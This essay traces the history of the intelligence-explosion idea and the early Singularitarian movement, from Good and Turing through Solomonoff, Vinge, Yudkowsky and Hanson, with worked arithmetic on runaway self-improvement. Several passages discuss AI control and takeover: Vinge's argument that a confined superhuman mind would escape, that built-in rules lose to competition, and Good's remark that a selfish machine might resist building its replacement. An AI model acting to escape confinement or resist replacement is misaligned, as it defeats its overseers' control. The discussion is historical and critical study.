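# The intelligence explosion and the early Singularitarian call to make it beneficial

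## What the early Singularitarians claimed and who they were

The Singularitarians were a small circle of technology enthusiasts who met mostly on e-mail lists in the 1990s and early 2000s. They expected machines to overtake people in intelligence within a few decades. They predicted that once a machine was better than people at designing machines, it would design a better one, which would design a better one still, leading to a runaway increase in intelligence that they called an intelligence explosion. They also urged people to work to bring this about and make it go well, rather than simply wait for it.

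A person can accept the prediction but reject the advice, for instance by concluding that nobody should ever build such a machine. Most of the movement's founding texts are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), who made the advice central. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. Yudkowsky was less strict about the prediction. He thought that someone who expected only an economic boom that ended poverty should spend their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected the whole planet to become computing machinery. That is hard to accept, because a boom does not require anyone to decide the goals of a superhuman mind.

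The advice also has two parts, which the early texts seldom separate. Hastening means trying to bring superhuman intelligence sooner, and steering means trying to make its arrival go well. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated introduction for newcomers in question-and-answer form, Worley asked for it to arrive as soon and as safely as possible, because people die in every year of delay. He saw no conflict between the two aims, since he expected the same research to bring the event closer and make it safer.

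### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an intellect far above the human level in all areas, so a program that only plays superb chess does not qualify. The British statistician I. J. Good had earlier used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for much the same thing, a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. The Singularitarians mostly used "the singularity" to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows. A person with a computer wired into the brain, or with genes altered for higher intelligence, would also count, though most of the group thought AI would come first.

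Recursive self-improvement drives the predicted runaway. A system improves itself, and the improvement makes it better at improving itself. A program that makes itself tidier improves recursively only if the tidier version is also better at finding the next improvement. In Worley's example, an AI learns to design computer processors and designs one that runs twice as fast as its own. It moves onto the new processor and, now thinking at double speed, finishes the next doubling in half the time. If the first round takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the endless series fits inside two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. This is why Worley could describe the singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast. No physical process does that, and the two-year total holds only if each doubling takes no more thought than the one before. Much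 of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about that condition.

Worley's AI becomes faster without becoming any cleverer. Yudkowsky had a more ambitious idea, a "seed AI" built to understand and rewrite its own design. In a glossary for the Extropians, a futurist circle described below, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that its builders need only bring it to the level at which it can keep improving its own source code without a fixed end point, rather than make it superintelligent themselves. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is now usually called takeoff, and the glossary defines a "hard takeoff" as one that lasts hours or weeks instead of months or decades. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was possible partly because a processor could run at two billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate of a neuron firing about two hundred times a second. This comparison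 shows that a machine could think fast, though its thoughts might not be worthwhile.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky later complained that people were mixing several meanings of "Singularity" into what he called "Singularity paste". He separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog, and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one for each meaning. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

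Accelerating change is the idea that technology speeds up its own progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) compared multiplying three tens, which makes a thousand, with adding them, which makes thirty. He argued that people expect the thirty and so fail to see how close the great change is. An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, so however steep it is, it never reaches infinity at any date. In Worley's example, by contrast, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

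The event horizon idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. It holds that humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that when this ends, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it will move, you must play at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win, so the example does not show that the future is wholly unpredictable. Vinge himself thought people could reason about that future. He subtitled *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and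 he asked in the abstract whether people could guide events so that they would survive.

Yudkowsky believed in the intelligence explosion, an idea he traced to Good. The idea starts from the observation that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can in turn raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The outcome depends on whether that average is above or below one. At 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10) before the process dies out. At 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and growth stops only when it reaches some physical limit.

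The core claims support one another, but the strong claims largely conflict. Yudkowsky illustrated the conflict with a forecaster who uses Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict what computers will be like in 2099, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived. She accepts the strong form of accelerating change. But her forecast contradicts the strong event horizon, because she is predicting a world shaped by minds greater than hers. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because AIs that think at the speed of transistors would design new chips much faster than Moore's Law predicts.

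So evidence for one idea may not be evidence for another. Decades of steady progress in chips support Kurzweil's curves, but they bear very little on whether each improvement a machine makes to itself would lead, on average, to 0.9 or 1.1 further improvements. An explosion could also follow a long period of slow progress. The Singularitarians did not always keep the ideas separate. Worley's answer to "What is the Singularity?" describes a single event that includes the quickening pace from language to the printing press to the Internet, the AI that designs its own processors, and a horizon beyond which everything is different.

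Current researchers generally use "intelligence explosion" to mean the feedback loop, and they divide it more finely. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes an explosion that runs on better AI software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI to speed up chip manufacture as well. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first, and the software loop also has the shortest delays.

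### The Extropians and their offshoot

Singularitarianism grew out of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use science and technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Its liveliest branch in the 1990s was the Extropians, a largely libertarian circle around the philosopher Max More. "Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy, and *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

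*The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dates the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, a run of fifty copies, to the late summer of 1988 and the e-mail list to 1991. More and his co-editor, T. O. Morrow, founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. At the Extropy Institute's first conference, in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, the roboticist Hans Moravec said in his keynote address that robots would inevitably supersede human beings. More described humanity as a transitory stage in the development of intelligence, and he hoped that people would merge with their machines and so take part in whatever came next.

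Max More called the Extropian attitude "practical optimism" and contrasted it with faith, by which he meant confidence that some outside power will deliver a better future. He thought faith made people passive, while practical optimism required them to make the future they want instead of waiting for it. He asked for care with powerful technologies but considered timidity the worse failing. The Singularitarian advice recognisably applies this attitude to a single invention.

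The Extropians were optimistic but distrusted government. More opposed "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts" because he thought no group of experts could understand an economy made up of people like themselves. IEET's history traces the politics to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and describes an early Extropian belief that an anarchic market produces order while the state produces decay. By 1998 More had softened his position, and the principle once called "Spontaneous Order" had become "Open Society", which he thought compatible with many kinds of non-authoritarian government. Outsiders noticed the politics as much as the technology. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) called the group a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and reported that its members wanted to privatise the oceans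 and the air.

Some of them were also afraid, more of nanotechnology than of AI. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in 1986 that machines could one day build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky's glossary lists two ways this could end in catastrophe: "grey goo", replicators that escape control and consume the living world, and "red goo", military replicators, which he thought were perhaps even more dangerous. This fear was not settled Extropian doctrine, since More's principles count nanotechnology among the coming benefits. But Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet, and that AI therefore had to arrive first. He still opposed any ban on nanotechnology, partly because he expected rogue states to ignore it and partly because he shared the Extropian dislike of suppressing research. That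 left building AI quickly as his main option.

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky asked him for the word and changed its meaning from believer to activist. In April 1999 he told the Extropians that he had set up a separate list for Singularitarians and that each new member needed approval. This announcement (Yudkowsky, 1999) is the first sign of the Singularitarians as a group of their own. According to Worley, they differed from other transhumanists in their priorities, working only on the technologies that led to the singularity and leaving every other advance to be made more quickly afterwards or to become unnecessary.

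The members expected a singularity soon. *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document written before the group had an institute, set 2010 as the target date and called 2005 better. Worley reported that his fellow Singularitarians' predictions ranged from the present to about 2030, after which most would assume that some disaster had permanently prevented a singularity. Both target dates passed without one, which counts against the group's judgement of timing but only weakly against the feedback argument, because that argument does not depend on a date.

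The early Singularitarians never had much of an organisation. When someone on the Extropians' list joked in September 2000 that believers in the singularity should be called "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky (2000) replied that the group was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. This was also his stated principle, inherited from Extropian individualism. In practice, though, he had redefined the name "Singularitarian", started the Singularitarians' own list and written the group's principles.

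### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | I. J. Good publishes his paper on the ultraintelligent machine. |
| 1991 | Mark Plus coins the word "Singularitarian". |
| March 1993 | Vinge presents his paper on the singularity at a symposium sponsored by NASA. |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky writes his first essay on the subject, *Staring into the Singularity*. |
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky issues *The Singularitarian Principles*. |
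| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and his backers create the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. |
| 2001 | The Institute publishes Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, on designing an AI with benevolent goals. |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, which brings the word to a wide public. |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute renames itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. |

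The Institute changed its name in 2013 because it had sold its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation in Silicon Valley, and had agreed to the change so that people would not confuse the two. MIRI (2013) added that the new name suited its move towards technical research and that its mission was unchanged: "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". This mission is about steering the creation of such intelligence and does not mention hastening it.

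## How the idea of an intelligence explosion arose, from Turing to Vinge

The Singularitarians inherited the idea of an intelligence explosion from mathematicians and computer scientists, who had been discussing versions of it for about forty-five years when Yudkowsky wrote his first essay on it in 1996. Many of the later disputes already appear in their papers, sometimes only in a footnote.

### Turing and von Neumann

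The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told the audience of a BBC radio discussion programme that thinking machines would not die and could converse with one another to sharpen their wits. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Samuel Butler had suggested in his satirical novel *Erewhon*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if such machines came at all, they would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In this passage he does not describe machines designing better machines, the step that turns a growing lead into an intelligence explosion.

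The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever-faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his paper for the NASA symposium, and said that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. In Yudkowsky's later terms, von Neumann was talking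 about accelerating change.

### Good and the machine that designs machines

I. J. Good combined the idea of machine intelligence with that of a runaway increase in intelligence. During the Second World War he was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, the documentary film-maker James Barrat describes how the two men played chess there and talked about intelligent machines.

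Good had described an intelligence explosion by December 1958, earlier than the 1962 talks to which Barrat dates the idea. He did so in a lecture at IBM about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to recognise shapes. The printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), reaches the subject only in its closing paragraphs. Good wrote that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing would be to give them "the aim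 of serving human beings".

He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put its arrival between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

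In 1962 Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* explained how people might get to such a machine. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but had spent only about a million of them on creatures in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one that matched or surpassed a baby Newton for a small percentage more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage there would be an "explosive development in science". In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed before.

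In the same essay, Good raised a difficulty with his own idea. A selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine, since the new one would replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A single machine that keeps improving itself is much closer to what Yudkowsky meant by a seed AI than a series of machines that each design the next. Good also considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain.

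Good expected the machines to give political and economic advice, which would be needed at least to deal with problems the machines caused. Curing disease would lead to overpopulation, and cheap robots would lead to unemployment. Because machines could exchange information much faster than people talking in a committee, several closely connected machines would amount to one. Good thought there should eventually be only one, "under the control of the United Nations", because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. His tone is playful, but a weakness of the plan is that he did not describe how the United Nations would control the machine, and he left the decision to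 merge to the machines themselves.

Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978, but he allowed that it might never happen. Machines might only ever combine a little intelligence with an immense memory. They would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would look uninspired beside the work of gifted people. In that case, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses. But Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such ceiling. In a footnote he considered whether a brain beyond a certain size might become impossible to organise, as a company or a country can grow too large, but he preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as how heavy a head the body can carry. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that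 even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Both remarks bear on whether each improvement would be as easy to find as the last.

### The 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wrote in a note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, that he based the paper on talks from October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963, and amended the draft in May 1964. Barrat reads the opening as a Cold War hope: Good had seen computing machines help win one war, and he believed that only better thinking could rescue people from the nuclear arms race and their other troubles. Good was thus urging people to build the machine soon about thirty-five years before Yudkowsky made that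 kind of advice part of the definition of a Singularitarian.

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would outdo every human at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could build machines superior to itself. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would fall far behind. His argument gives no further reason why one better machine would lead to a runaway series of them.

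Good did answer the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden's objection that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains were easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. As in 1962, he assumed that the gap between an ordinary mind and an extraordinary one was small and that more money would close it. In his account, people would build the first ultraintelligent machine themselves, and the explosion would come afterwards. Yudkowsky's seed AI reverses the order, since it starts the explosion while it is still far below ultraintelligence.

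Most of the paper is about the brain. Good adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons that fire together form the units of thought, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them. He was more confident about society, writing that people would fear, respect and perhaps even love the machines. He also wrote that these matters were real and urgent enough to deserve attention outside science fiction.

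Good's best-known claim is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". This is an odd safeguard, because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. It would need to be cooperative before anybody knew how to make it so, and if it were not, they would be unwise to take its advice. In the IBM lecture, Good had made the builders responsible for giving the machine the right aim.

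Later writers have often left the condition out. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good went on to the condition, and nothing marks the cut. This is a strange omission for an institute that works on making such machines safe. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a web page of extracts from the paper, makes the same cut. Barrat says that writers almost always leave out both the condition and the opening sentence about survival, but he gives no count, and Vinge printed the condition in full in 1993. Good is partly to blame, because his conclusion repeated without the condition that the machine would be the last invention "that man need make". He added there that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

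### Did Good change his mind?

Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend of about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good recalls his sentence about survival, attributes it to the Cold War, and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

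This evidence is thin because it rests on one document, which Barrat believed only Pendleton knew of. Barrat's book also argues that superintelligence may end the human era, and he was wrong by some years about when Good had the idea. The account is still probably right, because Barrat quotes Good's words at length and Pendleton had told Barrat of the change of mind before she found the document. The passage also ends with a line about man building "the deus ex machina in his own image", which matches the abstract of the 1965 paper.

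Good still believed in the machine but changed his view of its effects, though he only "suspects" that the new view is right. The reason he gives is rivalry between powers. In 1962 he had expected the machines of two rival powers to settle matters by joining together, but by 1998 he thought the rivalry would prevent anyone from stopping. His view may have changed gradually, since Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list papers he wrote in 1970 and 1982 among the earlier literature on the subject.

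### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) put Good's intelligence explosion into equations. He expected the explosion to follow a series of milestones. He thought the slowest would probably be a general theory of problem solving, which might take from one to fifty years. Five or ten years after that, a machine could be usefully working on improving itself, and a few years later one could have roughly human ability in several fields. He admitted that attempts at self-improvement had not gone well so far. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded on several other problems but had not found good rules of thumb for its own work.

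The model starts when machines can do computer science. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with its starting size counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI computers. Then:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the upper equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy new machines. The lower one makes computing get cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, so that twice as many researchers halve the time in which the price halves. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, because with a community of constant size the price then halves every four years, as he took it to be doing in 1985. Together the equations give:

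dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square produces the explosion. In ordinary exponential growth, a community twice the size grows twice as fast, but here, once c is large, it grows four times as fast. As a result, c reaches infinity at a definite date, as Worley's ever-faster processors do. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole community, the infinity point comes after 4.62 years. It comes after 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solving the equation exactly makes each date about a tenth of a year earlier.

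To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars that year but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. If ten million dollars a year were spent from then on, R would be 0.1 and the infinity point would come in about 2036, provided that somebody had solved the software problem by then.

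He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations stop being valid as they approach it. The weak part of his model was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. That fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and for the ones nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. This claim is much less cautious than it sounds, because nearly all of that growth comes when he had least reason to trust the model. In his own equation, the community is only about ten times its starting size a year before the infinity point, and it reaches a hundred times about six weeks before. The equations also do not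 allow for problems getting harder as the easy ones run out, or for the time it takes to build a factory.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that his estimate of the cost of human-level hardware might be three to ten times too low. But he added that he might have overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while scientists have to communicate by talking. Good had made the same point about committees.

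Solomonoff worried about how people would use the results. A scientific community a hundred times larger might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year, and he asked readers to imagine relativity, aircraft, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and digital computers all arriving together. People had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and he thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could explain. The machines could also predict the social effects of a decision. Announcing a prediction can sometimes make it come true. When several different forecasts would each come true if announced, he wanted the machine to have "ethical guidelines" for choosing between them. He did not discuss a machine that might refuse guidance, although Good had raised the question of control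 twenty years before.

### Vinge and the event that nobody can forbid

Vernor Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge also looked beyond machines that design machines and saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks might wake up together with their users; people might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes gave him a further reason to expect that one of them would work.

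The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge concluded from the steady progress of hardware that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That window is still open, though the dates Good gave, 1978 and the twentieth century, have passed.

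Vinge compared the runaway to evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such trials faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans, and he saw nothing to stop them from creating more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. The analogy shows why progress might speed up, but seeing no obstacle is weaker than having an argument that none exists. Vinge also described how the runaway might fail to happen. Most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed. If the minority was right, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because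 nobody would be able to automate the design work, and the runaway would never start.

Vinge was certain that the Singularity would happen if it could. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he argued, work would continue, because each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The Singularitarians later relied heavily on this claim. Vinge gave no examples of failed prohibitions. His argument is persuasive for small improvements that benefit whoever makes them, but less so for a final step that, on his own supposition, every government would be terrified of taking. Governments that shared this fear would have a common interest in watching one another.

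Vinge did not think people could confine a superhuman mind either. Eric Drexler had proposed confining such minds so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow channel of data to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 114 years to think for every hour the masters had, and Vinge argued that the prisoner would surely escape. The example shows that the prisoner would have plenty of time, but not that escape is possible. Vinge himself thought that speed alone counts for little, and he doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would gain any human insight in a thousand years. He considered a fast human mind the weak form of superhumanity. The strong form would think better as well as faster, so he expected it to be even harder to confine.

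Vinge did not trust rules built into the mind either. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He was thinking of rules that restrict what a machine can do. His argument does not clearly apply to Good's 1958 suggestion, which he did not consider, of giving the machine the aim of serving people, because a machine with that aim loses nothing by helping.

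Vinge thought humans could go extinct, and that this was perhaps not the most frightening possibility, since the new minds might use creatures of roughly human intelligence much as people use animals. But "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", he wrote, and so to make things happen in ways less hostile to people than others. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that it may not be clear what the right nudge is. Because he thought nobody could prevent the event but people were responsible for how it began, the only useful thing left to do was to try to steer it.

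The nudge Vinge proposed was intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more intelligent instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was probably much easier than AI, because humans have already solved the hardest problems of development and it should be simpler to build on human minds than to work out what they are. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks in any written intelligence test. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of one human and one computer, better software for groups working together, and direct links to the brain, where even a hundred bits a second would help stroke patients. He regarded the Internet as the fastest-moving project of this kind and thought people vastly underestimated it.

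Vinge had hoped that this route would be clearly safer, because people would take part in the change instead of watching it. By the end of the discussion he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution had made humans treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon". He also worried about what would follow if amplification succeeded completely. A person who lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating the same thoughts, and Vinge doubted that such an enlarged mind could have much sympathy for the person it had once been.

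## Whether self-improving machines would cause an explosion

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge saw nothing to stop it. Neither showed why a machine that can design a better one would lead to runaway improvement rather than slow improvement, or a few quick gains and then a halt. Later writers tried to fill this gap with arithmetic, and economists have recently tried to do so with data from AI companies.

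### Good's argument step by step

Good's argument has six steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine will be better than any human at designing machines.
4. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer can design a machine that is better still.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each one after it.
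6. So machine intelligence will rise rapidly and leave human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because Good compared his machine with any single human, whereas a large community would have designed it over decades. The machine could be a better designer than each member of that community and still be worse than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, if somebody could afford them.

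The gap between the fifth step and the sixth is larger. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 5% more intelligent, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

When the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument in 2010, he gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the premise that would rule out shrinking gains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes a later restatement of it: if a designer's intelligence goes up by some proportion, the intelligence of the systems it can design goes up by the same proportion. Gains of 10% then stay at 10%, and after twenty-five generations the machines are more than ten times as intelligent as the first. However, an explosion also requires the gains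 to keep coming quickly, which the thesis does not guarantee. If the first generation took a year and each one after it took twice as long as the last, twenty-five generations would take about 33 million years.

### Yudkowsky's calculation of 1996

In 1996, Yudkowsky reasoned that computing power was doubling about every two years because human researchers needed about that long to double it. If computers as capable as the researchers took over the work, the doublings would speed up as they do in Worley's example, taking 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years. These times add up to four years, so computing power would become infinite that long after computers matched the researchers.

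Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same two years of thought. Let each doubling instead need f times as much thought as the one before. After n doublings, the next one needs 2fⁿ years of thought, but the computers now think 2ⁿ times as fast as they did at the start, so it takes

2 × (f/2)ⁿ years.

Everything depends on whether f is above or below 2:

| Case | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
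|---|---|---|
| f = 1 (Yudkowsky's case) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| f = 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years |
| f = 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| f = 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | 67 years |
| f = 1, plus half a year of testing per doubling | 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.75 | 9 years |

With f at 1.5, the endless series still has a finite total, 8 years instead of 4. A runaway can therefore happen even if the problems get harder, as long as they do not get harder too quickly. With f at 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and computing power keeps doubling every two years, as it did when humans did the research. With f at 2.5, progress slows, and the tenth doubling takes about fifteen years.

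The bottom row of the table shows a different obstacle, which is that faster thought does not make a factory run faster or a physical test finish sooner. If each doubling also needs half a year of testing, no doubling can take less than half a year, however fast the computers think. Computing power then grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. A doubling every six months would still multiply computing power about a million times in a decade.

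Current models of AI progress represent the difficulty with a returns parameter, r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. It is related to f by r = 1/log₂ f, so r is 1.71 when f is 1.5, exactly 1 when f is 2, and 0.76 when f is 2.5. In this simple case, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

### Hanson's objections

On the Extropians' e-mail list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed reason to think computer power would double every two subjective years. The second objection amounts to asking why f should be 1. A day later Leitl (1996), another member of the list, rejected even Yudkowsky's starting point. He thought computing was already near saturation, with memory bandwidth hardly rising, and would advance in jumps separated by waits for new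 technology.

Hanson returned to the subject in September 1998, during a long exchange about Vinge's ideas in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He called Yudkowsky's calculation the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and compared it with history. If the doubling time depended on how much thinking all of humanity did, it should have shortened as the population grew. But the population had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time had not shortened to match. If it depended only on the people who worked on computer hardware, it should have shortened as their numbers rose. Hanson believed it had not, but he had no figures and asked the list for some. He doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

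Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that anybody could build current chips without their predecessors. This loop had produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. His point is strong against the view that feedback alone is enough, but weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario, because human engineers still did part of the work at human speed. Their loop resembles the bottom row of the table, where one stage never gets faster.

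In his reply in *Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave up the calculation as a forecast. He wrote that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified an infinite run of doublings. He still thought it understated the case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and that this kind of positive feedback tends to push things to extremes.

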